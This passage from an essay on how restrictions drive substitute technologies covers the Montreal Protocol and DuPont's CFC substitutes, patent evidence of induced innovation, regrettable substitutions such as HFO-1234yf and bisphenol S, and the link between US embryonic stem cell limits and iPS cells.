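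The substitutes were likely to earn better margins than CFCs. Each would require difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only a few large companies could hope to make them. DuPont was good at this kind of work and had already made a little progress. But Maxwell and Briscoe report that the companies expected to sell the new chemicals at 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs, and customers would pay that much only if governments took CFCs off the market.

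Estimates of the extra cost varied with who made them and when:

| Who made the estimate | When | Cost or price relative to CFCs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 1979 | At least 2 times | Parson, in Grist |
| CFC manufacturers | About 1981 | 2 to 5 times | Dugoua |
| A team of experts working for the EPA | 1987 | 3 to 5 times | Andersen and colleagues |
| CFC producers (selling price) | Mid-1980s | 5 to 10 times | Maxwell and Briscoe |

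The EPA's experts estimated what the new chemicals would cost to make, while the highest figures are for the prices customers would pay. If both were roughly right, much of the difference was profit.

Increases of this size would have added little to the cost of most products, because most contained very little CFC. A kilogram cost between $1.30 and $1.75 in 1987. If a refrigerator needed one kilogram, even a tenfold price would add only $12 to $16 to the cost of making it. Users worried mainly that their existing equipment might not work with a new chemical, and a gradual phase-in could solve much of that problem. In Becker's terms, the restriction spread small losses across many users, while the producers, who would normally have led the opposition, expected to gain.

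DuPont also preferred an international rule to an American one, because a treaty would bind its European competitors too. American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market when the United States moved away from CFC sprays, while European companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for sprays. By 1986, DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the Alliance thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

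Commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation, because much of it already existed in 1980. Margins on CFCs were thin by then and DuPont's chemists had identified candidate substitutes, yet the company organised the resistance to the EPA's proposal. By 1986 the science had changed and regulation had become more likely, and Maxwell and Briscoe count both among the causes. DuPont's own account leaves out money. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in March 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs. That may be true, but DuPont had made the more important decision in 1986.

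DuPont could foresee that a restriction would create a market for substitutes, but it could not control which ones customers chose, and the new business was less lucrative than it had hoped. Electronics companies used the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Rather than wait for DuPont's replacement, they switched to water-based cleaning or to manufacturing processes that needed no cleaning. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC sales. Congress also taxed the windfall that producers would otherwise have earned as CFCs became scarce.

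### Which came first

Commentators often say that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes were already available. Dugoua quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". She cites the economist Geoffrey Heal's 2016 book for the same view, along with a 2002 *New York Times* article that attributed much of the treaty's success to readily available substitutes. If that view is right, the treaty resembles the undemanding agreements that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, and we can learn little from its success about restrictions on technologies that are hard to replace.

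Economic theory also gives some reason to expect that the agreements countries keep will be cheap ones. In a 1994 model by the economist Scott Barrett, every country benefits when others cut their pollution, but each pays for its own cuts. A large group of countries will keep an agreement to cut pollution only when the cuts are cheap, and most of them would then have made the cuts anyway. Other economists have applied this argument to the Montreal Protocol, citing a 1987 EPA analysis in which the benefits, mostly avoided cancers, far exceeded the costs to industry. But this does not show that substitutes existed, because a government might reasonably accept an expensive restriction to prevent many cancers.

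The blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) describes Parson's response to a report by Matthew Nisbet, who had written that technological alternatives were already available when governments acted on ozone. Parson insisted that the crucial advances all came after the decision to cut CFCs by half, and that companies pursued them because of the coming restrictions. When the EPA asked DuPont in 1986 what it knew about alternatives, the company repeated what it had said in 1979, having done no research since. American producers protested throughout the negotiations that the alternatives were unproven. The many breakthroughs began in early 1988, and each was for a particular chemical in a particular use.

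Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, also thought the treaty had come first. He wrote that it was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Dugoua agrees but points out that Benedick's only evidence was two news articles.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who had argued that alternatives helped governments to regulate CFCs, replied to Parson in April 2011. He ridiculed the idea that regulation had made new technologies appear almost at once, and rejected the lesson that a climate law would do the same for energy. He also took Parson to be claiming that science alone had produced the regulation, but Parson's remark concerned only the American industry's decision to endorse mild limits in August 1986. Parson also allowed that the prospect of alternatives had helped a little. EPA officials and environmentalists had persuaded people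 to interpret DuPont's old message as a promise that some of these chemicals could be made to work with a few more years of effort.

Parson traced the opposing story to a 1993 article in *International Environmental Affairs*. For the article, researchers had interviewed ICI executives, who told them that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and that the American delegation was using the treaty to give the company an advantage. Parson did not name the article, but his description fits one that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. Maxwell's 1997 paper with Briscoe is more cautious, mentioning a breakthrough only as something European producers feared and describing DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited.

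Much of the disagreement disappears if we consider each use separately. Spray cans had good substitutes well before 1987. Recycling and more careful handling could also cut CFC use substantially at little cost, and companies were already making HCFC-22 on a large scale for some purposes. But in refrigeration and car air conditioning, a complete phase-out required chemicals that nobody had yet produced commercially or tested adequately for toxicity. Dugoua likens the problem to a cost curve that starts low and flat and then becomes steep. A 50 per cent cut lay mostly on the flat part, which helps explain why governments could agree to it. The total ban of 1990 extended well into the steep part.

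### Evidence from patents

In a study published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Dugoua (2025) used patents and scientific articles to test the order of events. She listed 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, taking 12 from an industry-related assessment issued in December 1988 and two from histories of the negotiations. She then searched American patents, and articles in about 2,500 scientific journals, for every known name of each molecule, including 40 for HCFC-22. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles.

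Very few of the patents on these 14 molecules date from before 1987, and their number was not rising before the treaty. The ban on CFC sprays evidently did not lead anyone to work on the molecules. The theory of induced innovation would predict this, because inventors have little to gain when the restricted products have cheap substitutes.

Chemical patenting might have increased in the 1990s for other reasons, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. She used hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From 171 of these, she chose the 28 whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. Her method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. If patents on the average CFC substitute rose by 23 a year and patents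 on the average pollutant by 2, the method would attribute 21 to the treaty. In simplified form, she estimated:

patents on a molecule in a given year = molecule effect + year effect + subject matter + β × (1 for a CFC substitute after 1987, otherwise 0) + error

The molecule effect accounts for some chemicals always attracting more patents than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all of them. To account for subject matter, Dugoua used software to sort the words in the documents into topics, so that a boom in one industry would be less likely to distort the result. The coefficient β measures the additional patents on each substitute after the treaty.

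She found 21 additional patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, a rise of almost 400 per cent from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Scientific articles increased by 13 a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1995, a rise of more than 500 per cent. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

These figures have two weaknesses. Dugoua chose the 28 pollutants because their earlier trends matched those of the CFC substitutes, so the match is not independent evidence that the trends would have stayed similar without the treaty. In addition, about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one substitute, and the method counts each of these patents more than once.

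Her second method largely avoids both problems. She treated the 14 substitutes as one, counting each patent once, and compared them with a *synthetic control*, a weighted blend of other chemicals that matches the substitutes' patent record before the treaty. A blend fitted only to the years up to 1980 still predicted the trend well until the treaty. By this method, patents rose by about 135 per cent, or 84 a year, and articles by about 180 per cent, or 49 a year. She then repeated the calculation for each comparison chemical as if the treaty had applied to it, and very few showed as large a gap. The smaller estimates are probably safer to rely on, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

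This tests induced innovation more closely than Popp's work on energy prices could. An earlier study had estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. Dugoua takes this as the expected price rise and calculates that each 1 per cent increase in the price of CFCs led to between 0.14 and 0.27 per cent more patents. Popp's figures for energy were 0.06 per cent in the short run and 0.35 per cent in the long run. Inventors seem to have responded to an approaching ban about as strongly as they do to higher energy prices.

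Dugoua also checked whether companies had made their inventions before 1987 and kept them secret. If they had, the treaty would have given them a reason to file patents before a competitor did, and filings would have jumped within months, but monthly counts rose gradually. Secrets were also hard to keep because producers had to test each chemical with the customers who would use it. DuPont and Allied, another large American producer, filed some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies. But most of their patents, including the most frequently cited ones, came in 1989 or later. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents.

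Public alarm about the ozone hole might have driven the research even without a treaty. To test this, Dugoua looked at six molecules with purely industrial uses, such as large cooling plants and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of them rose sharply too, so consumer pressure is unlikely to have been the main cause. The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the Ozone Trends Panel, which reported only six months after the signing. The panel's findings would have led companies to expect stricter regulation even if governments had signed nothing in 1987. Dugoua's estimates cover the combined effect of the treaty, its amendments and the national laws that followed.

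Her count also misses much of what replaced CFCs. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 HFCs had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15 per cent of their former uses. For the rest, users had adopted quite different technologies, reduced leaks, or given up products they did not need. A search for 14 molecules would hardly pick up the electronics companies' switch to water-based cleaning.

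### How one limit led to the next

Dugoua interprets the treaty and its amendments as a loop between regulation and research:

1. Governments agree on a modest limit that industry expects to be able to meet, and they make it binding.
2. Producers conclude that CFCs will become scarce and expensive, so they invest in alternatives.
3. The research lowers the expected cost of giving up CFCs.
4. Governments and companies accept a stricter limit, which gives producers a reason to invest more.

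The working paper Dugoua (2021) expresses this in a small extension of Barrett's model. The cost of cutting another unit of pollution depends on how much countries cut in the previous period:

new cost = old cost × (1 − r)^q

Here *q* is the size of the previous cut and *r* is the rate of learning. Suppose each unit costs 10 to cut at first, countries cut 50 units, and *r* is 1 per cent. The cost then falls to about 6 per unit. If governments will pay at most 8 per unit for a complete ban, they will refuse one in the first round and accept it in the second. In Barrett's original model the cost never changes, so a ban that is too expensive at first stays too expensive.

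The history does not fit the model exactly. In the model, costs fall because countries have already made cuts, but governments agreed on a total phase-out in June 1990, eight years before the 50 per cent cut was due. Most of the early research must therefore have been a response to what companies expected governments to do. The credibility of the 1987 limit was more important than its size, because a company that expected governments to repeal or ignore the treaty would have had little reason to start that research.

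The evidence is also stronger for some steps in the loop than for others. Research clearly increased after the treaty, but Dugoua does not measure how far the cost of the substitutes fell. Her estimate for patents covers the years up to 1992, so some of the increase came after the London agreement and cannot have contributed to it. For the period between 1988 and 1990, the argument depends more on Parson's account of the breakthroughs. Governments also had a scientific reason to tighten the treaty, because the Ozone Trends Panel had made a 50 per cent cut look inadequate. The loop probably explains why they were able to act on that finding more than why they wanted to.

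### What the loop depended on

The first patents on HCFCs and HFCs date from the 1930s, and Parson says any competent chemist in 1974 could have named a couple of dozen plausible replacements for CFCs. Companies still had to find cheap ways to make them, test their toxicity and adapt machines to them, but they did not have to discover a new class of substances. This fits Popp's finding about the value of existing knowledge to inventors. If the banned substance had had no known chemical relatives, even extensive research might not have produced a substitute.

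Fewer than half a dozen large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were also best placed to make the replacements. Their small number made them easier to monitor, and each could expect a large share of the new market. But this concentration made the restriction less fair, because small producers, especially in developing countries, could not compete in the new chemicals and lost their business.

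The treaty barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members, and members threatened to extend the ban to products made using CFCs. Without these measures, a factory could have moved to a country that had not signed and exported from there. Producers would then have had less reason to invest in expensive substitutes, since CFCs would have remained on sale. The threat mattered in developing countries too, because much of their CFC use was in factories that were owned by multinational companies or exported to richer markets. In 1990, governments added a fund to pay the extra costs of the transition in developing countries, whose consumption was growing quickly and might otherwise have undermined the treaty.

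All these conditions except the trade measures already existed in 1980, and CFCs already made up a small share of the cost of most products. The same companies had the same list of molecules, but they abandoned their research because they no longer expected a rule that would make it profitable. They resumed it after 1986, when they again expected such a rule. This is perhaps the best evidence that the restriction brought about the substitutes, because the chemistry had hardly changed in between.

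Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the same approach would work as well for greenhouse gases. Large CFC producers could expect to profit from the transition, and each user lost a little. Cutting greenhouse gases would concentrate the costs in some industries and spread the benefits widely, so the most influential companies would have more reason to resist the first modest limit.

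## Substitutes that carry a similar harm

The chemicals that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners were close relatives of CFCs, and they caused some of the same harm as well as new harms. This often happens when legislators restrict a substance by name. Manufacturers still own equipment designed around the banned chemical, so the cheapest replacement is usually the permitted molecule that behaves most like it. Molecules that behave alike tend to have similar structures, and the structure that made the old chemical useful may also have made it harmful. Researchers who study chemical policy call this kind of switch a *regrettable substitution*.

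HFC-134a became the main replacement for the refrigerant CFC-12 because its thermal and physical properties closely matched those of CFC-12, it did not burn and its toxicity was low (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015, *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*). It was also cheaper than the industry had feared. By 2015 it sold for about $7 a kilogram, slightly more than double the inflation-adjusted CFC price of the 1980s.

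### Four generations of refrigerant

The refrigerants can be compared on two standard measures. *Ozone depletion potential* is how much ozone a kilogram of a gas destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. *Global warming potential* is how much warming a kilogram of a gas causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

| Class | Example | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential | Lifetime in the atmosphere |
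|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC | CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | 100 years |
| HCFC | HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 12 years |
| HFC | HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | 13.4 years |
| HFO | HFO-1234yf | 0 | Below 1 | Less than two weeks |

The potentials of the first three gases are the official values in the Montreal Protocol's annexes, and their lifetimes come from Elkins's *CFCs and their substitutes in stratospheric ozone depletion*. The figures for HFO-1234yf come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

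Elkins explains that the hydrogen in an HCFC reacts with other molecules in the lower atmosphere, so much of the gas breaks down before reaching the ozone layer, though the rest still carries chlorine there. HFCs contain no chlorine and so do not deplete the ozone layer, but their carbon-fluorine bonds absorb heat that would otherwise escape into space.

Both potentials fall at each step from CFC-12 to HFC-134a, so these substitutes were improvements per kilogram. Some other switches were not, such as the one in home air conditioners, where the usual replacement for HCFC-22 was R-410A, a blend of two HFCs with a global warming potential of about 2,090.

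Total harm also depends on how much of a substitute people use. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the office that administers the treaty, reports that HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, mainly because users were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. HFC-134a causes about an eighth as much warming per kilogram as CFC-12, so an eightfold increase in use would cancel the improvement. At those growth rates, that would take 15 to 22 years.

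The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, already covered HFC emissions but had not stopped this growth. In October 2016, governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol and limited their production and consumption directly. HFCs were the first substances controlled by the treaty that do not themselves deplete ozone. Industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent from an agreed baseline by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045, and the rest by 85 per cent by 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment.

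The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026) reports that in the European Union (EU), which has its own HFC phase-out, companies placed 2 per cent less on the market in 2025 than the law allowed. Emissions fall later than production because equipment leaks gas for years. HFC emissions in 2024 caused more warming than emissions of all the ozone-depleting substances together, according to a preview of the 2026 assessment by the treaty's scientific panel, summarised in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025).

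The panel also reported that chlorine and bromine from those older substances were still declining. The World Meteorological Organization's bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the 2022 assessment. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Harm leakage, in the strict sense of damage to ozone, was therefore small, and the larger problem was a harm that the 1987 negotiators had not set out to prevent.

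### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) resemble HFCs but have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which reacts so readily that the gas lasts only days in the atmosphere. Carmakers adopted HFO-1234yf because a 2006 EU directive barred refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150, first from new models and then, from 2017, from all new cars. They could have used carbon dioxide, which has a potential of 1 by definition, but it needs much higher pressures and redesigned parts, while HFO-1234yf works in a system much like the old one.

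When HFO-1234yf breaks down, one carbon atom keeps its three fluorine atoms and ends up in trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). TFA dissolves in rain and hardly degrades. It is one of the PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated compounds known as "forever chemicals". HFC-134a can also form TFA, but more slowly and in smaller amounts.

Rayne Holland and colleagues at the University of Bristol used a computer model of the atmosphere to compare HFC-134a with its newer substitute, HFO-1234yf. Technology Networks' *“Climate-Friendly” Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising PFAS Pollution in Europe* reports that world emissions of HFC-134a are still about 22 times higher, yet HFO-1234yf may already produce three-quarters as much TFA. If so, a tonne of HFO-1234yf yields roughly 16 times as much TFA as a tonne of HFC-134a. That estimate assumes that HFC-134a forms little TFA, which is uncertain. Even on assumptions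 that favour HFO-1234yf, the model showed parts of Europe receiving up to 3.6 times as much TFA from it as from HFC-134a.

Dayanc (2026) writes in *EU chemicals agency warns widely used 'forever chemical' may pose greater health* that scientists had long considered TFA less harmful than many other PFAS. In June 2026, the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee recommended that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. In July, the European Food Safety Authority cut the acceptable daily intake of TFA from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, after new evidence that it alters the level of a thyroid hormone.

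It is too early to say that TFA does as much harm as HFCs. Food Ingredients First's *EFSA lowers trifluoroacetic acid safety threshold amid PFAS health concerns* notes that EFSA added an extra safety margin because so little is known about long-term toxicity. Pesticides also break down into TFA, so refrigerants account for only part of what people consume. But TFA accumulates, and a later ban would not remove what had already reached the groundwater.

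### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear plastics and the linings of food cans, and once commonly used it to develop the print on till receipts. A BPA molecule has two phenol rings joined by a carbon atom. The rings let BPA molecules link into long chains, but also let them bind weakly to the body's oestrogen receptors.

The EU banned bisphenol A (BPA) from baby bottles in 2011 and restricted it in receipt paper from 2020. Many paper makers turned to bisphenol S (BPS), which has the same two rings as BPA but a sulphur-based link between them. Shops could keep their printers, and companies could advertise the paper as free of BPA.

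*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 laboratory studies of BPS and the related bisphenol F. Both had hormonal effects of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. On average, BPS was about a third as potent as BPA in tests of oestrogenic activity, though results varied widely. Most of the studies used cells rather than animals, so they cannot show how much harm people suffer from everyday exposure. EU regulators still classified BPS as toxic to reproduction. In January 2023, almost 12 years after the ban on BPA in baby bottles, ECHA added BPS to the list of substances of very high concern, partly because it disrupts hormones.

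### Why the ozone rules kept tightening

The Montreal Protocol's members restricted HCFCs much faster. They added these chemicals to the treaty in 1992, five years after signing it, and later brought the final phase-out dates forward. Developing countries must now complete their phase-out by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes two ways to tighten the treaty's rules. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which takes effect once enough governments have ratified it. To cut a listed substance faster, governments can agree on an adjustment, which enters into force automatically. Once HCFCs were listed, governments could therefore set new deadlines without seeking approval from each national parliament.

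Standing panels of experts supply the evidence. One assesses the state of the ozone layer every four years, another studies effects on health and the environment, and a third reports on alternatives and their cost. NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, publishes the timetable for the 2026 assessment, which sets dates for drafts and outside reviews and calls for delivery by 31 December. Because the reviews are routine, a government that suspects a problem with a substitute doesn't first have to persuade others to investigate.

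Even so, replacing a substance twice was expensive. The treaty's fund for developing countries approved $150 million in 1999 to close China's CFC production, and later $385 million to phase out its HCFC production. Seidel and colleagues report that China spent $17 million of the first grant on a factory for HFC-134a, which the Kigali Amendment now restricts. The fund had a policy against paying to convert the same plant twice, and its agreement with India ruled out money for closing CFC plants that switched to HCFCs. In 2007, members told the fund's committee to revise that policy, but they were still arguing about it in 2015. An owner who expects no compensation for a second conversion has good reason to oppose restrictions on the first substitute.

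Governments can agree to pay less than the panels advise. In May 2026, the panel that studies alternatives estimated that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Several donors replied that the estimate was too high and that the previous round had left money unspent. In November, members agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

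The treaty also seems to work mainly where a usable substitute exists. Negotiators could add HFCs partly because alternatives were available for many uses. The treaty does not control nitrous oxide, much of which comes from farming, although Elkins considers it the most significant remaining threat to ozone among human emissions. In July 2026, Lesotho asked the expert panels for more information on the gas, then withdrew its proposal. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires, because the aviation industry has no fully satisfactory replacement.

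### Rules by list, by property and by class

A list of named substances is easy to apply because a factory manager knows what is forbidden and a customs officer can test the contents of a cylinder. But regulators must study each new, chemically related substitute and add it to the list separately, usually after companies have invested in it.

Legislators can restrict a harmful property instead, as the EU did when it limited the global warming potential of car refrigerants to 150. Such a rule covers molecules not yet invented, but it works only against the property it restricts. HFO-1234yf passed easily because the directive did not cover persistent breakdown products. Regulators must also be able to measure the property, and hormonal effects are much harder to measure than warming potential.

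The Kigali Amendment combines the two approaches by listing individual HFCs and weighting each by its global warming potential. A kilogram of HFC-134a therefore uses up about twice as much of a country's allowance as a kilogram of HFC-32. Companies can keep using small amounts of a strong greenhouse gas where they need it most but have a reason to choose weaker ones elsewhere.

The broadest rules cover a whole chemical class. The Austrian newspaper Kurier reports that after the EU banned some groups of PFAS, manufacturers quickly replaced them with similar PFAS, so the EU is now considering a ban on almost the entire family. The proposal covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a particular type, or more than 10,000 compounds. Delegates to the Montreal Protocol heard in November 2025 that nearly a third of the gases the protocol controls count as PFAS, according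 to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

A class this wide is bound to include some substances that do little harm, or much less than their replacements would. HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf both meet the proposed definition. HFC-32, which has a global warming potential of 675, does not, so a ban aimed at persistence could push some users of HFO-1234yf towards a stronger greenhouse gas.

Banning every ozone-depleting refrigerant at once in 1987 might have done more damage. The ban would have excluded HCFC-22, which companies were already making on a large scale, and industry would probably have demanded more time with CFCs. Ten extra years of CFC-12 would have done as much harm as about 180 years of HCFC-22 used at the same annual rate, judging by their ozone depletion potentials.

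Bisphenols present a similar difficulty. Soto and colleagues (2017) tested tetramethyl bisphenol F, a bisphenol designed for can linings, in *Evidence of Absence* and found no oestrogenic activity. A ban on all bisphenols would have removed it along with BPS. When the EU banned BPA from food packaging in December 2024, it extended the ban only to other bisphenols that regulators had classified as hazardous in specified ways, including toxicity to reproduction. This allows harmless bisphenols, but it also allows harmful ones until somebody has tested and classified them.

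Companies that sell a substitute will resist rules that cover it. In September 2026, Chemours, which makes the substitute refrigerant HFO-1234yf, backed carmakers' requests for more time under the proposed PFAS restriction (Climate Control News, *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension*, 2026).

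## Induced pluripotent stem cells and the limits on embryonic stem cell research

American politicians who limited research on human embryonic stem cells wanted to prevent the destruction of embryos. The main substitute, *induced pluripotent stem cells* (iPS cells), avoids this because laboratories can make them from a piece of skin. In this respect, they are a much cleaner substitute than the gases that replaced CFCs. Yet they did not entrench the limits soon after the first human iPS cells appeared in 2007. A new president relaxed the limits in 2009, and officials did not cite iPS cells as a reason to tighten them until 2026.

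### What the American rules restricted

An embryonic stem cell is *pluripotent*, meaning it can turn into any type of cell in the body. It can also copy itself indefinitely. According to CNN's *Stem Cells Fast Facts* (2026), the cells come from embryos four to six days old, often ones left over from fertility treatment. At that age, an embryo is a hollow ball containing a small clump of cells that would form the body. Removing the clump destroys the embryo. Biologists have to do this only once for each *line*, a population of cells descended from one embryo, because laboratories can grow and share the cells for decades.

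Congress set the first federal limit in 1996, before human embryonic stem cells had been isolated, by attaching the Dickey–Wicker amendment to the annual bill that funds the health department. Kheriaty explains in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* that the amendment bars federal money for creating embryos for research and for research that destroys embryos, discards them or puts them at undue risk. Congress has renewed it every year since, but it has never prohibited such research with non-federal money.

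In 1998, James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines. Government lawyers under President Clinton decided that the amendment covered only destroying the embryo, so federal grants could pay for later work on the cells. Kheriaty, who opposes the funding, thinks this stretched the law.

President Bush took office before any of that money had gone out. On 9 August 2001, he announced that federal grants could support work only on lines that already existed by that date, so destroying another embryo could not produce a line eligible for federal support. More than 60 lines qualified at first, but *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick) reports that only a small number were viable. The viable lines were genetically very similar and did not suit every purpose. Congress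 passed bills to widen the funding in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both.

Scientists with other sources of money could continue their work. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute derived new lines with private funds and distributed them widely. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research and created a state agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to spend the money. The agency has outlasted the dispute that led to its creation, and it now helps families of patients in the clinical trials it supports (CIRM, 2026).

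State money reduced, but did not eliminate, the cost of complying with the federal policy. One Harvard line, HUES9, turned readily into nerve cells and became the most widely used line outside the federal list. A junior scientist who worked on it with California state funding told Owen-Smith and colleagues that her experiments were very expensive and that her laboratory had plenty of federal money it could not spend on them.

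Four decisions set the federal limits between 1996 and 2026:

| Year | Decision | What federal grants could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Dickey–Wicker amendment | No research that creates or destroys embryos |
| 2001 | Bush's funding policy | Work on lines derived before 9 August 2001 |
| 2009 | Obama's executive order | Work on approved lines of any date |
| 2026 | Pause on new lines | Work on the 503 lines already approved |

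### How Yamanaka reset an adult cell

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, and a skin cell differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes are active. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off. Shinya Yamanaka, who worked at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and then at Kyoto University, guessed that the factors that keep an embryonic stem cell pluripotent might also make an adult cell pluripotent.

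By 2004, Yamanaka's group had 24 candidate genes for making ordinary cells resemble embryonic stem cells, drawn from its own research and other groups' work (Yamanaka, 2009, *Ekiden to iPS Cells*). The group could test them using mice it had bred, in which a drug-resistance gene switched on only in cells that resembled embryonic stem cells. The drug killed ordinary skin cells from these mice, so any that survived had probably changed type.

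Kazutoshi Takahashi, a member of the group, used viruses to carry the candidate genes into the cells. No cells survived the drug when he added a single gene, but several colonies grew when he added all 24. There are 10,626 ways to choose four genes from 24, so testing every combination was not feasible. Takahashi instead left out one gene at a time to see which ones were needed. He found that four genes were enough, namely Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. When transplanted into mice, the reset cells formed tumours that contained tissue from all three layers of an early embryo, which showed that the cells were pluripotent.

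Yamanaka announced mouse iPS cells in August 2006. On 20 November 2007, he reported that the same four factors worked on adult human skin cells, and Thomson's group announced human iPS cells the same day. One of the four factors, c-Myc, can cause cancer, but Yamanaka's group soon made the cells without it.

### Whether the restrictions prompted the invention

Bush's policy cannot have been the original motive, because Yamanaka chose his goal when he set up his laboratory in Nara, where he arrived in December 1999. American funding rules did not apply there, and he had money from his own institute. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency* (2012), Yamanaka says he wanted to avoid using embryos and to make cells that a patient's immune system would not reject. He also did not think a small new group should compete with the famous laboratories that were already learning to turn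 embryonic stem cells into heart and nerve cells, so he decided to try the reverse.

In the lecture, Yamanaka recalls that scientists in Japan were not allowed to use human embryonic stem cells at the time, which made the field "a distant and forbidden world" to him. It is hard to tell how much this influenced him, since his group worked on mouse cells, which were not restricted.

Yamanaka had a moral motive, but a limited one. Scientific American's *Turning Back the Cellular Clock* recounts his visit to a friend's fertility laboratory, where he was moved by seeing embryos under a microscope. He also stressed that he was not against using embryonic cells "to save patients". First Things' *Now They Tell Us* (December 2007) contrasted his remarks about the embryos with a *New York Times* editorial on the claim that Bush's moral stance had driven the discovery. The remarks show that Yamanaka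 shared some of the unease behind Bush's policy, but not that he was responding to the policy, since he could have felt the same without any government restrictions.

The small number of scientists who tried to reset adult cells also counts against a strong effect. Hundreds of companies patented CFC substitutes after the Montreal Protocol, but Yamanaka remembers few teams working on resetting adult cells when he began, although American scientists soon had good reason to want an alternative. This is probably because the goal looked less achievable. Chemists could list the likely replacements for CFCs in advance, whereas Yamanaka did not know whether he needed one factor or a hundred, and he expected the project to take 10, 20 or 30 years.

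Developing iPS cells took less than ten years, largely because of what scientists had learned from embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka wrote that his group could not have made iPS cells without the many studies of mouse and human embryonic stem cells since 1981. Scientists still needed human embryonic stem cells afterwards for comparison. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Dr. Shinya Yamanaka on Embryos and Little Girls* (2007) quotes a newspaper report that his American laboratory used them to check that iPS cells behaved like true stem cells. A worldwide ban on embryonic stem cells might therefore have delayed the substitute for them. This fits Popp's finding that inventors depend on existing knowledge, though here some of that knowledge came from the restricted technology itself.

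The restrictions more plausibly sped up the adoption of iPS cells once they existed. *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research* (Conger, 2011) summarises a study in *Cell* for which Christopher Scott, Jason Owen-Smith and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 scientific papers. Papers on human iPS cells rose from two in 2007 to 158 in 2010. Those on embryonic stem cells had increased much more slowly, from one in 1999 to 12 in 2001. Scott's team attributed the difference mainly to policy, saying that scientists were looking for an alternative to politically controversial cells.

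That comparison probably overstates how much the restrictions encouraged iPS research. By 2007, laboratories already knew how to keep pluripotent cells alive, and they could make iPS cells without finding embryo donors. Embryonic stem cell research also started slowly partly because federal policy provided no money for it before 2002. The numbers therefore reflect both how much the rules held back embryonic stem cell research and how much they encouraged iPS research.

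Many laboratories would have wanted iPS cells under any rules. A scientist studying an inherited disease can take skin from a patient and grow iPS cells that carry the patient's mutation. To get the same mutation in an embryonic line, she has to wait for parents at a fertility clinic to decline an embryo after genetic screening. For this work, iPS cells resemble Hicks's second kind of induced invention, one that would have been worth having even before the restriction.

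### Scientists who wanted both cells

Human iPS cells raised hopes that the political argument would end. But in the 2008 presidential campaign, the two parties still took opposite positions on stem cells, and Barack Obama promised to lift Bush's restrictions. He signed the order lifting them in March 2009, less than a year and a half after Yamanaka and Thomson announced the cells. About 49,000 people and organisations commented on the draft guidelines that followed.

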